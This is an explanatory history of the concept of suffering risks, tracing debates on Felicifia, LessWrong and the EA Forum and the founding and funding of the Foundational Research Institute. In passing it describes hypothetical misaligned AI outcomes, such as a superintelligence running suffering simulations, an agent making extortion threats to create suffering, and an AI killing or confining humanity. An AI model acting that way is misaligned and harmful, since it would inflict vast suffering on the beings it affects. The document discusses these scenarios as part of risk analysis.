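# How online forum debates shaped the priority given to future suffering risks in AI safety

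## What are suffering risks, and where were they debated?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a distant future in which humans, or machines they have built, settle other star systems and create enormous numbers of biological and digital minds. If even a small share of those minds led miserable lives, their total suffering could far exceed all that people and animals have endured so far. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the most discussed route to such a future. It could supply the technology for settling space and determine, perhaps permanently, which goals the settlers pursue.

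A handful of writers developed the concern from 2006 on, mostly on personal websites and discussion forums. In 2013 it became the mission of a small research organization, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The concern now influences research agendas and a sizeable grantmaking budget. The forum arguments came first, but it is hard to establish whether they caused any of this.

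### Two definitions

The term "suffering risks" came into use with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The paper originally defined them as events that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, gave nearly the same definition but added that the suffering must be severe.

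The yardstick here is history, and history is a low bar once a galaxy is full of people. Imagine a galaxy-wide utopia in which nearly everyone flourishes but people still get headaches now and then. With enough people, the headaches add up to more suffering than Earth has ever held, and the utopia qualifies as an s-risk come true. (Daniel's "severe" would probably keep it out.)

Some time after December 2019, the organization redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average across possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to a future with 10^32 miserable lives and ignores all other sources of suffering. The expected suffering is then 0.01 × 10^32, or 10^30 miserable lives.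 If the headaches in the utopia are together as bad as 10^25 miserable lives, they amount to one hundred-thousandth of the expected suffering, too little to count as significant.

The new wording can also include smaller catastrophes. Someone who is sure that humanity will never leave Earth expects comparatively little future suffering, so for that person a catastrophe smaller than the sum of past suffering could qualify. The Center on Long-Term Risk added the condition that only "action-relevant" suffering counts toward the expected amount, because the suffering people can influence may turn out to be tiny compared with the suffering they cannot.

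A reader on the EA Forum pointed out a problem with defining s-risks relative to expected future suffering. If a terrible event is almost certain to happen, the expectation already includes its suffering, so the event barely raises the total above what was expected and, on one reading of the definition, is not an s-risk. Comparing the future with the event to the future without it fixes this. But a risk can still stop counting as an s-risk for unrelated reasons. If people grow more worried about one catastrophe, expected suffering rises, and a second, smaller catastrophe may no longer qualify even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

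Both definitions are still in use. The LessWrong wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, keeps the older one, which compares future suffering with past suffering, and so does the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organization. Most of the scenarios people debate meet both definitions, but the choice affects how likely s-risks seem. A civilization that spread across galaxies and used 0.01 per cent of its resources for lifelike simulations of nature, including predators, would almost surely meet the older definition, which makes s-risks look close to inevitable if space settlement happens. Someone who reserves the term for the worst futures can agree with all of this and still call s-risks improbable.

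### Existential risk and extinction risk

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the older and better-known concept. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is the kind of x-risk in which humanity dies out.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into the technologically enhanced society he called posthuman. In a shriek, they become posthuman but achieve only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things we value. Bostrom did not give terrible futures a category of their own. He included one among the shrieks, alongside worlds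 that are merely disappointing. In this scenario, a human mind is copied into a computer and improves itself until it controls the world. The outcome would reflect one egoist's tastes and might, Bostrom adds in parentheses, be "worse than worthless".

The Center on Long-Term Risk objected that the definition "lumps together" vast suffering and extinction. Both an empty universe and a universe of torment curtail humanity's potential and contain nothing good, but the universe of torment also contains a great deal that is bad. Bostrom acknowledged a related assumption in his category of bangs, which takes for granted that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were better not to exist, he wrote, then humanity's ceasing to reproduce would be no disaster.

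The blurring got worse because many people said "existential" when they meant "extinction". The Center on Long-Term Risk gave the example of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose mission statement in September 2016 included the phrase "human extinction-level risks". This usage leaves no term for a future that humanity survives but would have been better off without.

Extinction and astronomical suffering in fact cut across each other. The wiki entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues illustrates this with four outcomes of a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended:

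| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone, then simulates many suffering alien civilizations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as pets, stunted but not in great pain |

All four are existential risks. Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what "potential" means. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of x-risks, then qualified this with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering may say that humanity has reached its potential there, making that future an s-risk but not an x-risk, while someone who thinks nothing could outweigh that much suffering will say the potential was lost.

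The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more lopsided example, an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Its article counts this event as an s-risk but not an x-risk. The example fits the older definition better than the article's current one. For someone who expects 10^30 miserable lives from other causes, 10^25 more would hardly be significant, so the event would not meet the current definition.

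The concept of existential catastrophe is also unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds its meaning unclear and asks, among other things, whether it should be defined by lost potential or lost expected value. The choice matters for s-risks because an event that makes a horrible future much more likely, while the best future is still possible, reduces the future's expected value but not its potential.

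### How suffering on this scale could come about

Accident and indifference are the easiest causes to overlook. Daniel used the paperclip maximizer, a stock thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any cruel aim, such a system might run simulations containing sentient minds, to study paperclip production or to estimate the chance of meeting aliens who could disrupt it. It might also create worker programs in which suffering guides behaviour, much as pain teaches a person not to touch a hot plate. In another of his examples, the first sentient machines cannot communicate in written language, and their makers hurt very large numbers of them without noticing.

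Factory farming is the usual precedent for suffering risks. DiGiovanni writes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. The people involved wanted cheap meat, and few of them wanted the animals to suffer.

Conflict between agents can lead to suffering that every party dislikes. Suppose one side cares about the welfare of others and its rival does not. The rival can threaten to create suffering unless it gets its way, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes as an extortion tactic. If the threat fails, the rival may carry it out to make its next threat believable.

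Suffering risks could also come from deliberate cruelty. A sadistic or vengeful ruler might gain control of powerful technology, or an AI might have causing suffering as one of its goals. Daniel thought in 2017 that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the problem, and that the other causes were more plausible because they don't require rare motives.

DiGiovanni divides s-risks somewhat differently, into incidental, agential and natural. Agential s-risks include all intentional harm, so carrying out a threat for strategic reasons falls in the same category as sadism. Natural s-risks involve suffering that occurs without anyone's intervention, as wild animal suffering does now.

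The Center on Long-Term Risk argued that although each s-risk scenario may be improbable, the chance that at least one occurs is fairly high. For example, ten independent scenarios at 2 per cent each would give a combined chance of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. But the inputs are guesses, and the scenarios are far from independent, since most of them need sentient machines, space settlement or both. The Center also concedes that an indifferent process could accidentally produce happy minds as well as suffering ones. Daniel held that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. They may differ partly because DiGiovanni's claim covers only the worst s-risks, though that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

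### The moral views and the places of debate

Nearly everyone agrees that astronomical suffering would be bad, but people disagree about how much priority to give to preventing it. Much depends on whether they accept suffering-focused ethics, which includes any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views are pluralistic and allow that other things matter too. The strictest view, negative utilitarianism, holds that only reducing suffering matters. Milder versions allow happiness to make up for suffering, but require a large amount of happiness to make up for a small amount of suffering. DiGiovanni also discusses the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. This view is compatible with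 valuing greater happiness for people who already exist.

Many of the people in the debate also belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA gave them donors, as well as readers who were used to comparing causes by scale, tractability and how few others were working on them.

The earliest venues were personal websites. Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who at first wrote under the name Alan Dawrst, began his, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, in 2006. Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, was active from late that year to the mid-2010s. A small group argued there at length about questions that few others took seriously. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, hosted much of the early debate about AI safety, and its users tended to treat human extinction as the central danger. The EA Forum came later, and its contributors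 included staff of the organizations whose priorities were being debated.

### What the records can show

A forum thread shows who argued what, when, and who answered. It does not show who read without posting, and those readers could easily have included a funder or a future researcher. Web pages are also hard to date because their owners revise them in place. The page for Daniel's 2017 talk opens with the later definition, gives the older one further down, and includes a passage that its editors changed in June 2019. A reader who relied on the date at the top would place the new definition some years too early.

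Grant records are good evidence of a funder's priorities, because money spent on one thing is not available for another, but a grant's label can understate or overstate the priority given to s-risks. Daniel observed that some ordinary AI safety work reduces s-risks whether or not anyone describes it that way. A grant to an organization that cares about s-risks may also pay for work that the donor values for other reasons.

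A footnote in the 2016 article credits a 2013 essay by Tomasik with essentially coining the term. This shows that the authors knew the essay and thought it deserved credit, but not whether they would have taken up the subject without it. Authors sometimes find sources after they have made up their minds, or leave out conversations that influenced them.

Given these limits, an argument counts as having caused a change if a participant says it did, or if a document recording the decision lists it among the reasons. Without such evidence, the argument counts only if the change followed it and other explanations are weak. The usual alternatives are a donor's existing convictions, the general growth of interest in AI, and several people reaching the same idea independently. Testimony can also be wrong, particularly when people explain their decisions years later, but it at least provides a mechanism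 that can be checked against other records.

A former staff member gave two reasons on the EA Forum for changing the definition of s-risks. Over the years, he and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback that the older wording was off-putting because it seemed to imply that a utopia with headaches ought to be prevented. The second reason came from the organization's own strategy. Under the older wording, an s-risk could be too small to be a practical priority even for people focused on suffering, which made s-risks in general look unimportant. Criticism from readers therefore partly drove the change, though a definition is much easier to revise than a research agenda or a budget.

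## What did the first blogs and forums argue?

The earliest writing on astronomical suffering grew out of a student's website. In the summer of 2005, when he was eighteen, Brian Tomasik gathered his philosophical essays into one document and sent it to a few friends. In June 2006 he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher who had argued in his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce wanted to get him a website and soon reserved a domain name for him. Tomasik taught himself HTML and put the essays online under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst.

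Tomasik recalls in *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, his account of the site's history, that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought it a moral priority to create new happy beings. His views changed after he spent time thinking about how awful torture is, was moved by Pearce's writings on the subject, and met a friend who believed that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. His essays reflected this change slowly. In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism. He also thought the word "utilitarianism" put people off, whereas almost everyone favours reducing suffering. The site never had a mass audience, and in 2013 it drew about 145 page views a day.

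Tomasik's first reason to fear space settlement was the suffering of wild animals. Most animals are small and short-lived, and vast numbers die within days of birth. He concluded that life on Earth already contains more suffering than happiness, so spreading it to other planets would multiply the suffering. A biography on the EA Forum says he did perhaps more than anyone else to establish wild animal welfare as a field.

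### Felicifia

Seth Baum started Felicifia in September 2006 as a personal blog and named it after the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. By the end of the year he had moved it to a new site where other people could post. In 2008, Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper built a second version as a conventional discussion forum, and users soon abandoned the first.

*Felicifia*, the EA Forum's short history of the site, names Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, among the contributors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, visited regularly in the early 2010s and credits the forum with introducing him to effective altruism. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) lists sixteen people, including Anthis, who were active on Felicifia and stayed involved in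 the movement after 2012. That is a lot for such an obscure forum, though Anthis selected people who stayed and doesn't say how many left.

Most of the community moved to Facebook and other social media around 2011 and 2012. Anthis says much of what people wrote there and in emails is lost. Felicifia went offline in 2018, but Louis Francini put up an archive in 2020. The surviving record is therefore best for the years when the argument about future suffering took shape.

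### Three scenarios from December 2011

Rob Wiblin, another Felicifia user, asked for examples of futures that would involve a lot of suffering. Tomasik gave three on 13 December 2011, adding that they were meant to stimulate people's imaginations and might not account for most of the probability.

The first was the spread of wild animals. Settlers might terraform other planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, and some enthusiasts might seed life throughout the galaxy. Since most sentient organisms never become superintelligent, the result would be many planets where animals eat one another.

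In the second scenario, people with astronomical computing power run simulations. Some would re-create human history, including its torture chambers and death camps. Scientists would run even more simulations to explore which kinds of mind are possible. Tomasik imagined trillions of reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward and punishment. He also imagined a simulated mouse self-aware enough to feel terror when a cat eats it.

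Tomasik credited the third scenario, suffering subroutines, to Shulman. In this scenario, an advanced AI might run certain simple learning algorithms everywhere because they were so useful, and those algorithms might resemble the brain's pain circuits closely enough to suffer. This could happen without anyone intending it. Shulman added that humane motives could prevent it where competition was not too fierce.

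Tomasik kept adding to his opening post, so later readers can easily misdate parts of the thread. In December 2011 he listed bad futures and invited readers to add more. He added proposals for what to do instead of reducing extinction risk on 5 December 2012. The next day he wrote the introduction that now appears above the scenarios, which claims that reducing extinction risk might do harm. In March 2013 he added a long defence of the claim that space colonization would cause net suffering.

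### The argument of February 2012

Replies on the forum have fixed dates, so they are a better guide to when the argument appeared. In February 2012, Ruairi asked other users how likely they thought good and bad futures were, and what to do about it, in the thread *should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?* (Ruairi, 2012). Ruairi gave his location as Ireland and is probably the Ruairí Donnelly on Anthis's list. Tomasik called this "the eternal question on this forum" and linked three earlier threads, including his own "A few dystopic future scenarios".

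Daniel Dorado estimated a 75 per cent chance that a long-term future with humans in it would be worse than the present universe. He called the figure "wildly intuitive" and based it on what people had been doing to animals with their technology. Carey was more hopeful, arguing that civilization had become less violent and that, if the trend continued, there might be an overwhelming obligation to preserve civilization. But he noted that predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and that humanity's survival might be a gain only if humans turned out more altruistic than whatever aliens would otherwise occupy this part of the universe.

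Tomasik offered numbers of his own "so that it can be criticized and refined":

| Outcome if humans survive and become posthuman | Probability |
|---|---|
| Vastly more happiness than suffering | 17% |
| Some more happiness than suffering | 5% |
| About equal | 25% |
| Some more suffering than happiness | 40% |
| Vastly more suffering than happiness | 13% |

Suffering outweighs happiness in 53 per cent of these futures, and the reverse is true in 22 per cent. But the extreme outcomes matter far more than the moderate ones, and vast happiness is more likely than vast suffering, at 17 per cent to 13. Tomasik's own figures therefore imply that survival is good in expectation for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and takes the two "vast" outcomes to be equally large. He said he doubted that it was, "especially from my negative-utilitarian-leaning standpoint", so his pessimism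 came mostly from his moral weighting rather than his forecast.

A day later he made more "unmeditated" guesses. He gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of surviving to develop human-level AI. If it did, he saw a 20 per cent chance of massive numbers of sentient simulations and a 12 per cent chance of humanity deliberately seeding other planets with life.

The best argument in the thread for expecting suffering to grow came from a user called Hedonic Treader. Ruairi had asked how long sentient life would last if humans died out tomorrow, since a long time would mean a lot of suffering. Hedonic Treader guessed roughly a billion years, and added that there might also be suffering on other planets that a spacefaring civilization could relieve. But to Hedonic Treader, all this suffering seemed small next to what advanced technology could create by turning the matter and energy of space into minds,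 if even a little suffering remained in the process. Tomasik said he had been about to write the same thing. Pearce, a major early influence on Tomasik, evidently drew a different conclusion, because Hedonic Treader had noticed that in a recent interview Pearce supported spending money on reducing existential risk.

Pablo Stafforini raised a different objection. The danger of extinction is concentrated in the next few centuries or millennia, while the beings whose lives Tomasik wanted to improve would be spread over billions of years. If near things are easier to influence than distant ones, preventing extinction should be easier than improving future beings' welfare by a comparable amount. Stafforini allowed an exception if some mechanism carried changes in the first generations forward indefinitely.

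"You make a good case," Tomasik replied, but he still hoped to change people's moral attitudes toward creating wild animals and suffering subroutines, and those attitudes might last if an AI preserved them. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the best-known group then working on AI safety, was trying to learn how to keep an AI's goals stable. The largest benefit of Tomasik's alternative to work on extinction risk depended on this research, which he thought unlikely to succeed, though he thought that even imperfect preservation would leave some shift in the right direction. He also said that he was not willing to increase the risk of extinction, whatever he thought of survival.

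### From bad futures to changing values

By December 2012 Tomasik had a fuller argument. He thought that if humanity survived, it was more likely to lose control of the future to Darwinian competition than to guide it by human values. People who work to prevent extinction often assume the opposite. In such a competition, the agents that expand fastest win whether or not they care about anyone, and they might run sentient simulations or suffering subroutines, or fight wars. He argued that averting an asteroid strike or a nanotechnology disaster would therefore mainly make a takeover by such agents more likely, with a smaller chance that human values prevail. Working to increase the odds of any Earth-originating AI at all could then have negative expected value.

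Tomasik anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubted that there was a moral truth. Even if there were, he saw no reason for a superintelligence to care about it, since many brilliant people understand how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

Tomasik was unsure whether the obvious remedy for runaway competition, a single power strong enough to stop it, would help. Nick Bostrom calls such a power a singleton. Tomasik thought humans might run more suffering simulations than an indifferent AI would, partly because they would simulate minds like their own. He wrote, "Simulating paperclips doesn't hurt anyone, but simulating cavemen (and cavemen prey) does." Humans would also have more reasons to run simulations, including aesthetic and sentimental ones as well as scientific ones.

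Tomasik decided to try to change human civilization's values before anyone built such an AI. He especially wanted to promote concern for wild animals and for artificial minds that don't look or act like people, and he was already working with friends to set up a charity for wild animals. Because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes lasting damage to humanity's potential, Tomasik could say that he too was reducing existential risk, though not by preventing extinction.

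If competition will override human values, improving those values beforehand accomplishes little. Tomasik acknowledged this in another Felicifia essay, but answered that a singleton was likely enough, perhaps above 25 per cent, for values to matter. Shulman disputed the premise about competition on his own blog. He argued that colonists who care about welfare would lose almost nothing in the race to expand if they put off spending resources on happy lives until they had reached the farthest galaxies they could. In a second post from 2012, which Knutsson (2017) later disputed, Shulman argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient to produce.

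Shulman also posted a long reply in the thread itself on 8 December. Tomasik conceded that it made him think the future was more likely to be good on balance by the standards of people who minded extreme pain less than he did. His own position stayed mostly the same, because he gave extreme pain so much weight that he and Shulman could have disagreed even if their forecasts had matched. He would want thousands of years of happy life in exchange for one minute of burning at the stake. A thousand years is about 526 million minutes, so that is a ratio of over a billion to one. He expected the future's total pleasure and total pain to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and a surplus of pleasure that size could not make up for much burning.

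### The essay and its advice to cooperate

Tomasik reworked this material into an essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which he first wrote in December 2011 and heavily revised in 2012 and 2013. The current version keeps the three scenarios and adds a fourth heading, "black swans", for sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents. That figure can't be compared directly with his February 2012 table, because it doesn't count happiness.

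The central argument is about energy. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of the light its star gives off. A civilization that harvested far more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does now. Unless very little of that computation involved suffering, total suffering would rise, even if the colonists relieved the suffering of every wild animal on every planet they reached.

Tomasik also disputed the idea that people should wait, because later generations will know more and can stop if expansion looks like a mistake. This assumes that those generations will do the right thing. He guessed that most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

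Tomasik used a simple calculation to weigh the possibility, which Carey had mentioned, that aliens would colonize space if humans did not. Suppose colonization by aliens is worth −1, colonization under human values is worth −0.5 because humans are kinder, and aliens will come with probability P if humans stay home. Then colonizing is better than staying home when P is above 0.5. But human values may not control the expansion. If there is an even chance that a rogue AI or blind competition takes over, with results as bad as the aliens', the expected value of colonizing drops to −0.75, and P must be above 0.75. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

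In another version, the rogue AI's outcome is worth H, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. Colonization is then better only if P exceeds (H − 0.5)/(H − 1). The threshold is 0.5 if the rogue AI causes no suffering, and about 0.95 if it is ten times as bad as ordinary alien colonists. The inputs are little more than guesses, and Tomasik says such calculations are a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization is good or bad.

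Tomasik nevertheless advises against opposing space settlement. He argues that other people will keep developing the technology, that stopping them would take extreme measures, and that those who continue will end up with most of the power. He therefore thinks suffering reducers should offer not to obstruct expansion if the expansionists take precautions against suffering. This deal gives up a tiny chance of complete victory for a much better chance of getting part of what suffering reducers want. It also allows for the 30 per cent chance that colonization reduces suffering.

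He supported this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the best strategies were never the first to take advantage, but they did retaliate. Tomasik recommended the same conduct toward space enthusiasts, including temporary retaliation if they showed no interest in reducing suffering. The analogy is loose because Axelrod's players had equal power and could punish each other, while a few suffering reducers had little power to retaliate.

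Tomasik's more practical worry was reputation. He feared that suffering reducers might become a hated group, tainted by association as other movements have been by their violent members. Almost the same passage appears in a Felicifia text of 18 March 2013, which calls the group "negative-leaning utilitarians". The later essay calls them "suffering reducers", a change similar to the renaming of his website in 2008. Shulman had encouraged this thinking about cooperation. In one of the clearest cases in this early record of an argument changing someone's mind, Tomasik writes that he resisted at first and eventually decided Shulman was right.

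It was harder to say whether work against extinction did harm. In the March 2013 text, Tomasik wrote that he would press a button to stop posthumans from colonizing the galaxy, yet he thought the extinction-risk community's projects might still be acceptable, since most catastrophes would damage civilization without ending it. A survivable nuclear war could leave a crueller society that colonized space anyway. In an example calculation, he scored bad colonization at −1 and good colonization at +1, for an expected value of −0.4. Preventing a 0.004 chance that nuclear winter permanently halts technology would lower expected value by 0.4 × 0.004, or 0.0016. Preventing a 0.16 chance of a survivable war that would make the future 5 per cent worse, with a 0.2 chance of colonization, would raise it by 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, also 0.0016, so the two effects cancel out.

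The two sides cancel exactly, and Tomasik admitted that he chose the numbers to make them do so. He also seems to have left out the fact that a civilization spared from nuclear winter would still have only a 0.2 chance of colonizing space. Including this lowers the estimated harm to 0.00032 and makes preventing nuclear war look good even by his standards. But Tomasik moved the other way. On 19 March he added a note at the top saying that the argument now convinced him less, and that he worried more that the extinction-risk community was causing astronomical amounts of suffering in expectation.

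### Scattered remarks on LessWrong

LessWrong readers had some contact with these ideas. By early 2012 a user had published a post there, *Friendly AI and utilitarianism*, linking to a debate he was having on Felicifia with "Alan Dawrst (Brian Tomasik)". A commenter wanted the Singularity Institute to answer one of Tomasik's questions. Tomasik was puzzled by the institute's interest in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Tomasik said power politics would decide the outcome unless the institute built the AI in its own basement.

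Strategy discussions at the time focused on other topics. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the first post in a series that began in March 2012, listed 25 example questions about how to steer the arrival of advanced AI. They covered arms races, fundraising, recruitment and whether to do research on a seastead, a floating settlement outside any country's territory. None was about whether a failed attempt at safe AI could lead to something worse than extinction.

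One commenter warned that a "friendly" AI that was not quite friendly "could create a living hell for the rest of time". He thought most people would behave abhorrently if given unlimited power, and that small initial differences could send humanity's extrapolated wishes in very different directions, so CEV might be hell for some share of all beings. He suggested considering a true paperclip maximizer, which would leave the universe lifeless and free of suffering. Elsewhere in the comments, someone explaining another user's view listed "Eternal Torture" among the possible results of one AI design, between a lifeless universe and a failed utopia, but the commenters went on discussing something else.

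The subject came up again that August, when a user asked about the choice between building AI and uploading human minds into computers. He suggested that an unfriendly AI would probably do nothing worse than wipe out humanity, but that uploads might do something worse. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent LessWrong contributor, replied that people had known of this argument since at least 1993, but that a failed attempt at friendly AI could also be worse than extinction. He added that nobody knew how to weigh such considerations except by intuition, which seemed extremely unreliable.

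Another user then supplied the general argument. Think of all possible AI designs as points in a space. Designs that cause outcomes worse than extinction lie close to the friendly ones, because an AI has to be concerned with minds like ours, or at least to keep them around, before it can get their treatment horribly wrong. Someone aiming for a friendly AI and missing slightly is therefore more likely to hit one of these than someone who never aimed at friendliness. (The explanation of why they lie close together is the usual one; the comment simply asserted that they do.)

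One reader hoped that the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford would develop the point, or failing that, Wei Dai. Another tried to list ways an AI could miss the target. It could lack an essential value, have a false one, or hold the right values but be wrong about which programs are conscious. Neither of his examples of mistakes about consciousness turned out worse than extinction. Someone, evidently Wei Dai, replied that the clustering claim seemed obvious and that he wasn't sure what else he could usefully say about it, but it was not obvious to at least one reader. He guessed that AIs which extracted their values automatically from humans were riskier than ones with values coded by hand.

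### Why the idea stayed marginal there

LessWrong users later disagreed about how familiar suffering risks had been on the site. In a 2017 discussion, a user called komponisto said he had thought they were part of the site's conventional wisdom all along. Kaj Sotala, who had posted the link under discussion, remembered the usual view being that if AI went wrong, everyone would most likely just die, and that the next most likely result was a future that made people happy while violating their values. He couldn't recall anyone arguing that suffering risks were particularly plausible.

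The 2012 threads are consistent with both memories. People mentioned hellish outcomes casually, as though everyone knew about them, and Wei Dai pointed out in 2017 that searching the site for "hell simulations" turned up old discussions. But the clustering argument got a few sentences and no proper write-up. Sotala had considered the need for separate strategies against the worst outcomes one of the main contributions of the article he linked, and Komponisto himself conceded that this need might rest on assumptions that had not been conventional wisdom.

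The views and posts associated with the idea probably didn't help its reception. In March 2012 it appeared alongside antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence, and a recommendation that someone consider building a machine to sterilize the universe. An earlier post asking whether existence was worth the suffering in it got ten downvotes, and much of the discussion below it was about how badly it was written. Readers could dismiss the writing or the remedy without considering the question of probability. Moderators also deleted a notorious 2010 post on a related subject, which may have discouraged people further.

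Vocabulary was another obstacle. One user said in 2017 that odd words such as "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) had obscured similar ideas in earlier articles, and that he probably would not have read those articles even if he had found them. Tomasik's essays are fairly plain by comparison, but he was writing mainly for utilitarians. He asked them to spread concern for animals and artificial minds, which gave a programmer interested in AI design little to work on.

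Wei Dai thought that preventing astronomical suffering called for much the same work as preventing extinction. He had always thought that humanity would eventually need to build a friendly AI that could spread through space and stop suffering wherever it arose, including suffering caused by aliens. Tomasik thought such an expansion would more likely add to suffering than relieve it, so he could not treat the two as one project.

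## How did forum writers build a research organization?

On 11 July 2013, Brian Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name an organization that would research future suffering. The organization became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), and its web domain was registered on 30 August, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In October, Tomasik left Microsoft, where he had worked on Bing for four years, to concentrate on research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page reports that FRI spent nothing that year because volunteers did all the work.

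Tomasik explained in *My Donations Past and Present* why he wanted research to come before campaigning. He was unsure whether many of the usual ways of reducing suffering did more good than harm. Before 2005, for example, he had encouraged his parents to give to environmental groups, but he later concluded that protecting habitats often does net harm because it preserves so much wild animal suffering. He thought people trying to reduce suffering should spend several years on such "foundational" questions, which is presumably where the institute got its name.

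### Swiss support and the first staff

Tomasik described his collaborators as "friends in Switzerland". GBS Switzerland (a chapter of a German secular humanist foundation) and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH) supported the institute. Future suffering was a minor interest for both groups at first. In 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation, about 70 per cent of their spending went on grants to other organizations and about 25 per cent on Sentience Politics, a think tank concerned with animals.

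FRI spent 28,422 US dollars in 2014. The Swiss groups recorded 29,204 Swiss francs for research that year, a category that also included a blog, so the two figures probably cover some of the same spending. In 2015 the groups spent 72,261 francs on FRI. Tomasik writes in his CV that he raised the whole 2015 budget and hired the first full-time employee, whom he doesn't name. These claims are compatible if he found the donors and the Swiss groups handled the money.

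Brian Tomasik was FRI's clearest link to Felicifia. By February 2015, the Swiss group GBS Schweiz described him as FRI's director and "our researcher" on its page *Brian Tomasik*. Jonas Vollmer, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists as a co-founder, evidently came from the Swiss group and later led the organization as co-executive director. Kaj Sotala came from LessWrong and was at FRI when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, announced a grant to him in July 2015. Caspar Oesterheld, who now studies cooperation between AI systems, was a researcher at FRI from 2016 to 2018.

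GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to a new charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), in November 2015, and EACH dissolved the next month. FRI became one of EAF's projects, alongside Sentience Politics, general outreach and a scheme that raised donations from poker players. FRI soon outgrew the other projects. Excluding grants to other charities, research accounted for about 10 per cent of the Swiss groups' spending in 2014, and FRI accounted for about 18 per cent in 2015. In 2016, FRI received 39 per cent of the donations that EAF divided among its own projects.

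The board was responsible for most of that increase. Donors who chose a particular project gave FRI only 14 per cent of their money, but the board gave it half of the 877,918 francs in unrestricted funds. EAF says the board considered both donors' interests and where it thought the money would do most good. Even so, the few people on this small charity's board seem to have made future suffering a priority before most of its donors did.

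FRI also recruited advisers from outside these circles, including Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had discussed Tomasik's essays on wild animals in a book about the future. In *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute*, Häggström (2016) wrote that FRI was even further from mainstream thinking than Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which he considered cutting-edge. He neither endorsed nor rejected Tomasik's warning about taking wildlife to other planets. One reader of his blog wondered whether, by this reasoning, "a big joint euthanasia" would be ethical.

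### The case for compromise

Tomasik had long worried that people would see suffering reducers as enemies of humanity. Fifteen days after the naming poll, he wrote the first version of an essay arguing that suffering reducers should bargain with people who wanted different futures. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) generalized the argument beyond the deal over space settlement that he had already recommended.

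In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which will impose the winner's values on the future. Each side has a 50 per cent chance and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from fighting. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and about keeping some of every species. The welfarists could leave those alone and remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least. If each side scores this deal at 60, both do better than by fighting. The deal works because both sides have diminishing returns, so each can satisfy its most important wishes with only part of the control.

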